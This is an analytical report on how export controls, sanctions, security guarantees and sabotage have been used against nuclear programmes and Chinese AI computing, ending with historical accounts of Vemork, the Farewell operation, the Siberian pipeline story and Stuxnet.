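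2. The second starts with the sellers in China's grey market. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 of them, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and it adds chips that buyers smuggled in for themselves. The total through 2025 comes to about 700,000.

The two methods agree, which is reassuring, but both depend on guesses. Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI based its figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the allegedly missing chips, so the first method's estimate would change a good deal if either case proved unfounded.

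Other estimates provide less confirmation than they seem to. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese websites and estimated that about 140,000 chips had entered China in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work and estimated a total equivalent to 452,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI used part of it in its second method, so all three estimates share some assumptions.

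Epoch AI's figure leaves out computing power rented abroad and licensed sales. If all the chips approved by May 2026 had arrived, they would have added more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. On 1 December 2026 he accepted before a congressional committee that some chips had ended up there, according to a congressman who was present. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer who would divert them. A day earlier the company had said it would require some foreign data centres to use its software for checking where chips are. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

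In early December Congress was considering several bills, which some members wanted to attach to the annual defence bill. One would make chipmakers track advanced chips, another would let Congress block sales to China, and a third would press allies to stop selling and servicing chipmaking machines there.

### Whether the controls slow China

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s made up about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's at the end of 2025, which implies that China had about 9% of the world's total. The smuggled chips provided roughly as much computing power as a single American AI company, xAI, had at the time.

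Grey-market prices are further evidence of a shortage. Smuggled chips could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Few people would pay that much for an Nvidia chip if a Chinese one worked as well, which weakens Nvidia's argument that Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers don't need to smuggle its products.

Chinese factories have not filled the gap. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its main AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* judged this too few to train the largest models, because the supply was divided among many companies and had a high defect rate. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Allen also stresses how hard it is for China to reproduce American chips without the machines that make them.

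Chinese models are closer to American ones than these numbers suggest. Most comparisons put the best of them only months behind. A country with a tenth of the chips can stay that close partly because published research and earlier models show which ideas work, so a follower can skip many failed experiments.

The gap between the best models does not show every effect of a chip shortage. A company short of chips may train one excellent model but be unable to run it for many customers or try many new ideas. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

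Huang makes the main case against the controls. He argues that American companies should sell to China and keep it dependent on their technology, because a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market in which to grow. Those chipmakers could then compete with Nvidia elsewhere, and the United States would have given up a lasting advantage to delay China by a few years. Salisbury similarly argues that nuclear controls can lead a government to learn to make its own parts.

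SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity to stop limiting Huawei's production by the end of 2025. It calculated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 silicon wafers a month, out of SMIC's advanced capacity, which it conservatively estimated at 45,000. The supply of the fast memory used with the chips would then limit production, and China would have to build another industry to make it.

But the argument works only if China would accept being dependent. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it. It had been funding a domestic chip industry since well before 2022. The controls probably strengthened that policy and gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have chosen Nvidia. Lifting them now wouldn't necessarily bring those customers back, because the Chinese government has learned that the United States can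 cut off the supply.

The controls have very probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, but how much they have delayed its models is unknown. The machine controls seem harder to evade than the chip controls. Nvidia sells chips by the million through dealers, while ASML sells a few dozen extreme ultraviolet machines a year to a handful of customers, who need its engineers to install each machine and keep it running.

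### Rare earths and retaliation

Like the United States, China has a chokepoint. It refines about 90% of the world's supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and industrial motors. Other countries have deposits, but refineries take years to build.

In December 2024, the day after the United States issued its rules on chipmaking, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the country. All three metals have military uses. In April 2025 China required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, this time in response to American tariffs. Some carmakers soon ran short of magnets and had to stop production lines.

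The most direct exchange of controls came that autumn. In September 2025 the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. Listed companies had until then been able to keep buying through unlisted subsidiaries. In October China announced much wider controls on rare earths, which also covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material, an approach copied from American controls on goods made abroad.

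Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, met at the end of October, and both sides suspended their new rules for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended. China had used its own export controls to get an American one suspended, which neither the Soviet Union nor any customer of the Khan network had been able to do.

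After the rule on overseas data centres appeared, China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate again if the United States persisted, but did not say how, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Any further tightening risks the loss of rare earth supplies, at least until other countries have built refineries.

### Encryption and AI models

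Software is harder to control than chips because anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing. The United States learned this with encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could sell it at home but usually had to weaken it for export, often by limiting keys to 40 bits.

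A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which was already too few to be secure. In January 1997 a student at Berkeley used about 250 university computers to try keys and found the right one in three and a half hours.

Strong encryption left the United States despite export controls. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed the source code of a new version as a book, which the controls didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

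The controls kept encryption weak in many ordinary products for most of the decade, which probably helped American intelligence read the messages of people who never thought about encryption. They did little against anyone who cared enough to download PGP. They also left a lasting flaw, because many websites went on supporting the weak export versions. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick web browsers into using those versions.

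A trained AI model is a file of billions of numbers called weights. The January 2025 global rule put the weights of the most advanced models under export control, except for those their developers had published. A licence requirement can't stop weights from spreading once a company has put them on the internet. The United States never enforced this control, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

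AI models can be easier to control than encryption software. PGP was a small program based on published mathematics, and a good programmer abroad could have written something similar. An advanced model is very expensive to train, and its developer can keep the file private while customers send questions to the developer's computers and get back only the answers. A government can therefore restrict who has an account. In June 2026 the United States issued a directive restricting access to models made by Anthropic, an American AI company.

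People can evade restrictions on access to a model by using false names or resellers, as they can with export licences. The restrictions also can't take back answers the model has already given, and a rival can train its own model on many of these, a method known as distillation. A thief who copied the weights would get the whole model at once, but would still need many chips to run it for millions of users.

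## Sanctions, threats and offers to governments seeking weapons

Export controls withhold the goods that a weapons programme needs. Economic sanctions can also cut off aid, loans, banking and ordinary trade. They may slow a programme in three ways:

- by starving it of money and imports;
- by punishing the country until its government gives in;
- by deterring other governments from starting a programme.

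Depriving a weapons programme of resources is hard because it usually takes a small part of a government's budget, and leaders can protect it while everyone else goes without. Punishment works only if the government minds the losses more than it wants the weapon. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, spoke of people having to "eat grass or leaves" (quoted in Asterisk). Jacob (2023), who studied Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, finds that sanctions have sometimes helped to end a programme, either by limiting its resources or by changing the government's motives.

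About a third of all economic sanctions succeed by one common count, but a stricter count of the same cases found only five successes. Nooruddin (2011) objects that such counts have a selection effect, since they include only sanctions that governments imposed. They leave out cases of deterrence, such as a government that drops the idea of a bomb for fear of losing American loans.

### Miller's argument

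Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that American sanctions have worked mainly as a deterrent. Until the mid-1970s, the United States often objected to other countries' nuclear plans but rarely punished them. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress passed laws that, under certain conditions, cut off aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing equipment. Presidents usually have some reason to spare a friendly country, so putting the threat into law made it more credible.

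The threat of sanctions mattered most to countries that had a lot to lose. Miller measures their dependence on the United States by trade, economic and military aid, and the number of American troops they hosted. He argues that from the late 1970s, dependent countries no longer started weapons programmes. The countries that still did had little to lose, so sanctions fell on the governments least likely to give in.

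Sanctions against programmes already under way succeeded in only three of Nicholas Miller's 22 cases, Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book by Saunders, Coe and colleagues. But nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*. The kind of country seeking the bomb also changed, from American friends such as France, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, according to The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014).

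The 14% success rate can't prove the argument, because sanctions that deterred nobody would also fail most of the time. Miller's statistical comparison of countries between 1950 and 2000 is better evidence. Once the laws were in place, countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to seek the bomb. If the theory is right, imposed sanctions should also work when a government didn't expect them or underestimated them. South Korea and Taiwan fit the first case, since they began their programmes before the laws existed. Iraq and, for a time, Iran fit the second, because many countries joined in punishing them.

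The NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group began operating in the same decade and may explain part of the decline. Miller gets similar results when he controls for treaty membership, but Fuhrmann points out that the treaty's existence alone may have changed what every government expected. The effect of dependence is also hard to separate from that of protection, because a country with American troops on its soil has less need for a bomb.

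The United States didn't always enforce its own rules. The historian Jayita Sarkar, writing in the same roundtable, lists fuel shipments that President Carter allowed to India and American silence over a suspected South African test in 1979. Fuhrmann infers from Miller's work that there would now be far more than nine nuclear powers without American policy. Fear of sanctions probably stopped some programmes, but the number of new ones fell from about a dozen to a couple, and those numbers are too small to show how many it stopped.

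### South Korea gives up a reprocessing plant

In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from South Korea, about 20,000 soldiers. President Park Chung-hee doubted that American protection would last and started a secret nuclear weapons programme. He planned to get plutonium by buying a reprocessing plant from France and a reactor from Canada.

The Indian test made American officials look harder at such purchases. By the end of 1974 the embassy in Seoul had concluded that South Korea was in the early stages of developing a weapon. South Korea joined the NPT in April 1975, but the treaty allows reprocessing under inspection, and South Korea signed the contract for the French plant in the same month.

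The United States then pressed both the buyer and the sellers. South Korea wanted an American loan for its second nuclear power station, and American officials tied the loan to cancelling the French plant. In December 1975 the ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked whether South Korea was prepared to risk its whole partnership with the United States, including its security. Canada, whose reactor had supplied India's plutonium, also would not sell South Korea a reactor until the French plant was cancelled. France would not break a signed contract, but it would let South Korea cancel if French companies were compensated.

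South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant in January 1976. That May the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, warned that the United States would review its entire relationship with South Korea if the country pursued a bomb. In December President Park Chung-hee suspended the weapons programme.

The threats worked because no other country could replace what South Korea stood to lose. South Korea's plans for nuclear power gave Washington more leverage, and *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that such plans generally do. But South Korea cancelled the plant several months before Congress passed its first sanctions law, so the case supports Miller's claim about dependence better than his claim about legislation.

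The United States also offered reassurance by leaving its remaining troops in place and repeating its promise to defend South Korea, so the threats were not solely responsible for the cancellation. Threatening the alliance was risky, because doubts about it had led Park to want the bomb in the first place. In 1977 President Carter revived those doubts by announcing that he would withdraw the ground troops, but he later dropped the plan. South Korean scientists extracted a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without declaring either experiment. But fifty years after the cancellation, the country still has no reprocessing plant and no bomb.

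### Pakistan and the price of an ally

Pakistan also depended on American aid, but Washington sometimes needed Pakistan more than it wanted to stop the bomb:

| Year | What had changed | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Pakistan wanted to buy a French reprocessing plant | Stopped aid |
| 1978 | France had withdrawn from the sale | Resumed aid |
| 1979 | American officials had learned of Pakistan's enrichment plant | Stopped aid again |
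| 1981 | Soviet troops had occupied Afghanistan | Waived the law and offered $3.2 billion over six years |
| 1990 | Soviet troops had left Afghanistan | Stopped aid and held back fighter aircraft |
| 1998 | Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons | Imposed more sanctions |
| 2001 | The United States was preparing to attack Afghanistan | Lifted the nuclear sanctions |

A 1985 law allowed US aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush kept certifying this until 1990, although by then Pakistan could very probably assemble one.

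The political scientist Andrew Coe, another reviewer in the roundtable, argues that American offers failed because Pakistan expected to get the aid whether or not it stopped seeking a bomb. Miller doesn't think the waivers show a lack of commitment to non-proliferation, since the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union. Sarkar replies that a policy with so many exceptions is a case-by-case policy in practice. Her argument is stronger, because a government deciding whether to build a bomb will look at what happened to Pakistan, whatever Washington's reasons were.

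In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) cites Pakistan and Taiwan as evidence that a credible threat can halt a dependent country's programme. Pakistan eventually built the bomb, so threats can only have halted particular stages of its programme. American pressure may have done more to keep Pakistan from declaring or testing the bomb. Bell (2023) credits American policy with the deals that kept the Israeli, South African and Pakistani arsenals undeclared, and Pakistan held off testing until India tested again in 1998.

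### Oil and banking sanctions on Iran

Julia Macdonald, also writing in the roundtable, uses Iran to show that American sanctions are weak when the United States acts alone. The United States had little trade left with Iran by the mid-1990s, so further American sanctions could hurt Iran only if other countries joined them.

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme from 2006. The United States then put pressure on foreign companies through their banks. A law of December 2011 threatened foreign banks with the loss of their American accounts if they handled payments for Iranian oil through Iran's central bank. Few large banks can do without dollars, so most gave up their Iranian business. The law exempted banks in countries that significantly reduced their purchases of Iranian oil, but American officials reviewed each exemption every 180 days, so buyers had to keep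 reducing their purchases.

In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, disconnected many Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to just over a million. From 2013 much of the money from the remaining sales had to stay in the buyer's country, where Iran could spend it mainly on local goods. The economy shrank, and the currency lost more than half its value.

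Iran's nuclear programme kept growing under sanctions, from about 3,000 installed centrifuges in late 2007 to about 19,000 in 2013. But the sanctions helped persuade Iran to negotiate. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek relief from sanctions, and his government agreed to interim limits that November and to the full nuclear agreement in 2015. By then the United States had also dropped its demand that Iran give up enrichment altogether. It is hard to say how much Iran would have conceded without that change.

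### North Korea, Libya and promises of relief

A threat of sanctions works only if the government believes it can avoid them by stopping its weapons program. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019) develops this point, arguing that the United States has made its threats believable but not its promises.

North Korea is Miller's best example. It traded almost nothing with the United States, so Washington had little to cut off. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze the reactor and reprocessing plant that could supply it with plutonium, in return for two power reactors, fuel oil and better relations. The freeze lasted eight years. North Korea secretly began work on enrichment during that time, but Miller points out that the United States had already delayed promised benefits, including sanctions relief. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested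 its first bomb in 2006.

The Security Council responded to North Korea's tests with increasingly harsh sanctions, which covered most of the country's exports by the end of 2017. China handled nearly all of North Korea's trade but never cut it off completely, because it didn't want the country to collapse. Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, and in 2024 it used its veto to end the work of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. Pakistan's usefulness to other governments had similarly protected it from punishment in the 1980s.

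Libya looked like a success for longer. The United States imposed sanctions on it in the 1980s over terrorism, and the UN did the same in 1992, after Libya refused to hand over the suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The sanctions made it harder to maintain the oil industry, which paid for nearly everything else. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, surrendered the suspects in 1999, and in December 2003 he renounced nuclear and chemical weapons.

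Some officials in Washington credited the March 2003 invasion of Iraq with frightening Muammar Gaddafi into giving up his weapons programs. But Libyan envoys had raised the subject with American officials as early as 1999, which suggests that years of economic pressure mattered too. Libya was also giving up very little, because it had barely begun to build its enrichment plant, whereas a country with a working one would have had more to lose.

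The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya within a year of the 2003 disarmament deal. In 2011 a rebellion broke out in Libya, NATO aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already described the deal as a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. North Korea had tested two nuclear bombs by then, and Gaddafi's fall gave its government a good reason to keep its weapons.

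Iraq dismantled its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes after the 1991 war, yet the sanctions stayed in place, and in 2003 the United States invaded in the mistaken belief that the programmes were still active. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran while Iran was complying with the 2015 agreement. Miller suggests involving Congress earlier, so that the next president is less likely to undo a deal, and using government export credits to deliver the benefits quickly. Neither measure would do much to reassure a leader who mainly fears an invasion.

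### Petrovics's comparison of threats and offers

Petrovics compared the main policies, measuring each country's programme by the number and size of its enrichment and reprocessing plants. She counted opening or enlarging a plant as acceleration and closing or shrinking one as rollback. Countries with weapons programmes rolled back in about 8% of the years she studied and accelerated in about 15%.

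The table converts her main estimates into odds ratios. A figure of 2.0 means that a policy was associated with twice the odds of that result in the following year. Only the figures in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them.

| Policy the country faced | Odds of rollback multiplied by | Odds of acceleration multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
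| Military dispute (threat, show or use of force) | **2.8** | **1.9** |
| Explicit military threat | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Sanctions over its nuclear programme | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Reduced diplomatic ties | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Nuclear cooperation agreement | **1.8** | 1.2 |
| Limited defence agreement | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Foreign aid | 1.0 | 1.2 |

According to Petrovics, lasting cooperation reassures a government about its security, while coercion confirms its fears. Her estimates support her preference for cooperation less firmly than her summary suggests. Military disputes are the only form of coercion with a clear risk of acceleration, but they also have the highest estimate for rollback. The estimate for nuclear sanctions is so uncertain that they could have halved or doubled the odds of acceleration. Her results do not contradict Miller, who also expects sanctions to do badly against existing programmes.

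Nuclear cooperation agreements, in which countries promise to work together on civilian nuclear energy, are the only offer with a clear apparent benefit. Part of that benefit may come from the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which sign many of these agreements and account for 58 of the 103 years in which Petrovics's data record a rollback. The data count it as a rollback when the United States closes an old enrichment plant, even if nobody persuaded it to.

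Petrovics also used her results to estimate how a package of cooperation would have affected the chance of rollback in 2005, when talks with Iran and North Korea broke down and both faced new sanctions and threats. Compared with no agreement, it would have raised that chance by more than 40% for Iran and by 25% for North Korea. These estimates apply average results to two unusual governments. They also depend on both governments believing the offer.

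In "The Risks of Cheap Talk", a chapter in *Atomic Backfires*, the collection by Herzog and colleagues, Petrovics examines the counterproductive consequences of threatening sanctions. In economics, "cheap talk" means statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up. An empty threat can show a government that it has an enemy without depriving it of anything, and one carried out slowly gives it time to find other suppliers. Miller's case relies on a different sort of threat, since American presidents had to obtain or use a waiver to avoid applying the laws of the 1970s.

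### Security guarantees

Protection is the most valuable thing the United States has offered in exchange for giving up the bomb. Under a security guarantee, a strong country promises to defend a weaker one, if necessary with its own nuclear weapons. The United States has made such promises to its NATO allies and to Japan, South Korea and Australia. The Soviet Union protected its Warsaw Pact allies and suppressed their nuclear ambitions.

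A security guarantee removes a reason to want nuclear weapons, which sanctions can't do. It also makes later threats more effective, because the protected country could lose that protection. West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan all gave in to pressure from the United States, whose protection they couldn't replace.

A country that promises to defend an ally so that it won't build nuclear weapons takes on a large risk. It may have to fight a war it would otherwise have stayed out of, and a nuclear-armed enemy could then strike its cities, so allies never entirely believe the promise. The French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York for Paris, and France built its own bomb. The United States tries to ease such doubts by stationing troops abroad, which is expensive but means that an attack on the ally would also kill Americans.

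A protector can't easily use its security guarantee as a bargaining tool. Coe argues that American offers to France and Pakistan failed because both countries expected to receive the benefits anyway. The United States could have made its offer to France conditional by threatening to leave the country undefended, but that threat would have strengthened de Gaulle's case for a French bomb.

South Korea now poses this problem again. In the 2023 Washington Declaration, the United States gave it a larger part in planning for nuclear war, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build its own nuclear weapons. But public confidence in American protection has declined since then, according to Do Young Lee's contribution to *Navigating the New Nuclear Map*. Polls regularly find that most South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons.

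Lauren Sukin's chapter in *Atomic Backfires* uses a survey experiment in Britain to argue that an ally's credible nuclear guarantees can backfire. One possible reason is that people who believe the ally would use nuclear weapons may also fear that it will use them too readily.

If South Korea did start a nuclear weapons programme, the United States would have to decide whether to punish it. Highsmith (2023) considers this question in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* Nearly all of America's non-nuclear allies have accepted strict legal obligations not to build nuclear weapons, so a programme would break a treaty as well as annoy the United States. But South Korea is far richer than it was in 1975, and the United States relies on it for ships, memory chips and help in containing China. Carrying out a threat to cut it off would now harm both countries, and South Korea's government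 would know that.

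## Sabotage by commandos, faulty parts and computer code

Governments can still sabotage a rival's weapons programme when sanctions don't stop it. They secretly damage its equipment or supplies, hoping to gain time without starting a war. If the victim can't prove who did it, it has a weaker case for retaliating, and leaders who would rather not fight can use the doubt as an excuse not to.

Saboteurs need a way in, which may be a person, a delivery of parts or a computer file. They also need to know where the bottleneck is, because wrecking one of eight identical pumps achieves nothing if the plant can run on seven.

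Victims of sabotage usually rebuild. An explosion destroys machines but leaves the drawings, the budget and the engineers (unless the saboteurs also kill them, as some governments have done), so the victims tend to build the replacements faster than the originals. They also find out how the saboteurs got in and close that route.

### The heavy water plant at Vemork

Norsk Hydro's heavy water plant, by now under German control, stood in a steep valley at Vemork in southern Norway. In November 1942 Britain sent 34 commandos in two gliders to destroy it. Both gliders and one of the aircraft towing them crashed before reaching the plant, and the Germans killed the survivors, bringing the number of dead to 41.

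Nine Norwegians made the next attempt. They had trained in Britain, where the plant's former chief engineer, who had escaped, could describe the building to them. On the night of 27 February 1943 they crossed a gorge that the Germans had left almost unguarded, got into the basement and blew up the equipment that brought the heavy water to its final concentration. About 500 kilograms of heavy water went down the drains, well over twice what Norsk Hydro had lent to France in 1940. Nobody died. The saboteurs left a British submachine gun behind so that the Germans would blame Britain instead of shooting local people. Britain was already at war with Germany, so it had no need to deny involvement.

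The plant was producing again within months, and the Germans had strengthened the guard so much that a second commando raid looked hopeless. On 16 November 1943 the Americans sent more than 140 bombers instead. Most of the bombs missed the plant, and the bombing killed more than twenty Norwegians. The heavy water equipment in the basement survived largely intact, but the Germans concluded that the plant was too exposed and decided to move the remaining heavy water to Germany.

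The barrels had to cross a lake on a railway ferry, the *Hydro*. Norwegian saboteurs arranged for the shipment to go on a Sunday, when fewer people would be on board, and hid a bomb in the hull the night before. The ferry sank in deep water on 20 February 1944, killing 18 people, 14 of them Norwegians. A few barrels floated because they were only partly full, and the Germans recovered them.

None of this delayed a German bomb, because Germany had given up on building one before the first successful raid. The Allies didn't know that, so the raids were a reasonable bet at the time.

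The sabotage probably kept Germany from building a working reactor. Its last experimental reactor, which physicists assembled in a cellar at Haigerloch in early 1945, held about a ton and a half of heavy water and failed to sustain a chain reaction. Later calculations suggest that it needed about 50% more of both heavy water and uranium. The raid and the sinking had destroyed roughly a ton of heavy water, and Germany had also lost months of production. Even with a working reactor, though, Germany would have been years from a bomb, because it had no plant for extracting plutonium.

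### Sabotaged supplies

A programme that depends on imports can be sabotaged before the goods arrive. On 6 April 1979 an explosion in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, damaged the core of the Osirak reactor shortly before its French makers were due to ship it to Iraq. A previously unknown environmental group claimed responsibility, but most accounts blame Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The French repaired the parts and delivered the reactor, and Israel bombed it in 1981.

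Another method is to sabotage goods before the buyer installs them. Gus Weiss, an economic official on the staff of the US National Security Council, suggested this to the CIA's director in January 1982, according to his own account in *The Farewell Dossier*. The Farewell documents listed goods the Soviets were seeking, and Weiss proposed that the United States supply some of them, altered so that they would look genuine on arrival and fail later. He thought the plan would help the United States even if the KGB discovered it, because the KGB would then distrust everything else it had stolen.

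American companies helped prepare the goods. Weiss reports that doctored chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines ended up on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He also claims that the Soviet space shuttle followed a design NASA had rejected.

Weiss was well placed to know, but he was describing the success of his own idea, and he gives no dates, places or estimates of the damage. He also says the Soviet Union never detected the operation. Thomas Reed, a colleague on the council's staff, wrote that the Soviets came to realise they had been stealing bogus technology and no longer knew which equipment to trust. If Weiss is right, the Soviet Union suffered whatever damage the faulty goods did but went on trusting its other equipment. The operation would have been much more damaging if Reed is right, though he offers no more evidence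 than Weiss does.

The operation couldn't go on indefinitely, because NATO governments used the same documents to expel or expose about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Weiss says this wrecked Soviet technology collection in Europe. It may well have hurt the Soviet Union more than the bad chips did, but it also removed the people who had been carrying the chips home.

### The Siberian pipeline

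Reed's memoir, *At the Abyss* (2004), also contains the most famous story about the operation. He wrote that the KGB went to a Canadian supplier to steal software for controlling a new gas pipeline, but American intelligence had altered it first. The software supposedly ran normally for a while, then raised the pressure until the pipeline blew up, in what he called the largest non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space. Reed said that the explosion happened in the summer of 1982 and that the CIA had approved publication, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*.

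Reed had joined the council's staff that January, so he could have heard about such an explosion at the time. Weiss's mention of flawed turbines on a gas pipeline also offers some support. But turbines aren't software, and Weiss doesn't mention an explosion, which would be a strange omission from a list of successes. Weiss died a few months before Reed's book came out. The CIA's approval of the text is also weak evidence, because it shows that the agency saw no secrets worth protecting, which would also be the case if the story were untrue.

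The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) relies largely on Reed to retell the story but gives a different date, around Halloween. It acknowledges finding no primary documents.

The main witness against him is Vasily Pchelintsev, who in 1982 ran the KGB office in the Tyumen region, the likely site of the blast. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast* he recalls only one gas explosion there that year, in April, near Tobolsk. Builders had laid a pipe through a marsh without weights to hold it down or a bend to let it expand. On a warm day it stretched and rose out of the ground, and in the cold night it shrank and snapped. The fire ignited a second pipe 12 metres away. Nobody was hurt, and workers rebuilt both sections in a day. The pipes supplied the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, not Western Europe.

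The KGB veteran's account explains why pilots saw a huge fire in the wilderness and includes details that others could check, though he might be expected to deny an embarrassing failure. An Inside Story review of Thomas Rid's book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* adds that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage don't mention the attack either, and that specialists doubt anyone could have hidden such code in the simple software of 1982. Schneier (2020), in *Story of Gus Weiss*, was still unsure whether there had been an explosion.

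The attack that Reed described probably never happened. The Soviet Union probably did receive doctored goods, but nobody has published evidence of how much time it lost as a result.

### Stuxnet

Iran has received doctored goods too. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) note in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that a foreign intelligence service reportedly tampered with Turkish frequency converters for the pilot centrifuge plant at Natanz, though the damage was limited. Stuxnet, a self-copying computer program discovered in 2010, also attacked frequency converters by changing the instructions they received.

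According to published accounts, the United States and Israel developed Stuxnet together, although neither has formally admitted it. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) reviews how the plan came about. Israel was pressing for an air strike on Natanz, which President Bush didn't want to support while American troops were fighting in Iraq. He also doubted that negotiations alone would satisfy Israel, so he asked for a third option.

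The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so somebody probably carried Stuxnet in on a removable drive, perhaps without knowing it. Once inside, it could make the centrifuges spin dangerously fast for 15 minutes, leave them alone for about four weeks and then slow them down. The operators saw old readings that looked normal while this happened, and they blamed human error.

IAEA inspectors visited regularly, and their reports give a partial view of what happened. In November 2009 the plant had 8,692 centrifuges in groups of 164, known as cascades. Over the next few months Iran replaced about 1,000 of them. The worst trouble was in a hall of 18 cascades known as A26:

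| A26 cascades | Enriching | Kept ready without uranium | Stopped or disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| End of January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Up to 10% of these centrifuges broke in a normal year, and the plant lost slightly more than that within a few months.

Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable but uncertain explanation for the damage. The code contained almost exactly the normal operating speed of Iran's centrifuges, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But nobody had confirmed that the plant used the particular brands of converter that Stuxnet looked for. The plant's safety systems might also have saved many centrifuges, and the hall could have received a badly made batch of them. However, Iran's president admitted in November 2010 that malicious software had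 caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges.

### How much time Stuxnet bought

Natanz's output of low-enriched uranium rose even though the plant lost more than a tenth of its machines. By late 2010, it was producing 91 kilograms a month, about 65% more than in 2009, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2011).

The inspectors' figures suggest a simple reason. In November 2009 only 24 cascades in the whole plant were enriching uranium, or about 3,900 centrifuges out of 8,692. Most of the others were standing by, or Iran had installed them but not yet started them. By the end of January 11 cascades in A26 were disconnected, but the number enriching had dropped only from 24 to 23. Iran had a great deal of slack, and most of the visible damage fell on it. (Stuxnet may also have caused some of the earlier decline, from 28 cascades enriching in August.)

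Albright and colleagues point out that output was still far below the centrifuges' designed level, and that Iran was using more uranium to produce each kilogram of enriched uranium. They think Stuxnet failed if the aim was to destroy the whole plant quickly, but may have succeeded if the aim was to break a limited number of centrifuges unnoticed. A later report by the same institute, quoted by Iran Times, concludes that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium.

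The institute also argued that 1,000 centrifuges might be a serious loss, because Iran perhaps had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 in total. It had 9,000 in place and had already broken about 1,000 in normal use, so replacing those lost in the attack would take between a fifth and a half of the remaining materials. But Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013, most of them the same model, so either the estimate was too low or Iran found more materials.

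The political scientist Jon Lindsay is more sceptical in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). The Cato Institute quotes him as concluding that Stuxnet at best slowed the rate of enrichment for a while. He also questions the popular idea that computer attacks let the weak hurt the strong. Stuxnet took so much expertise and preparation to build that he expects such weapons mainly to give strong states a little more power over weaker ones.

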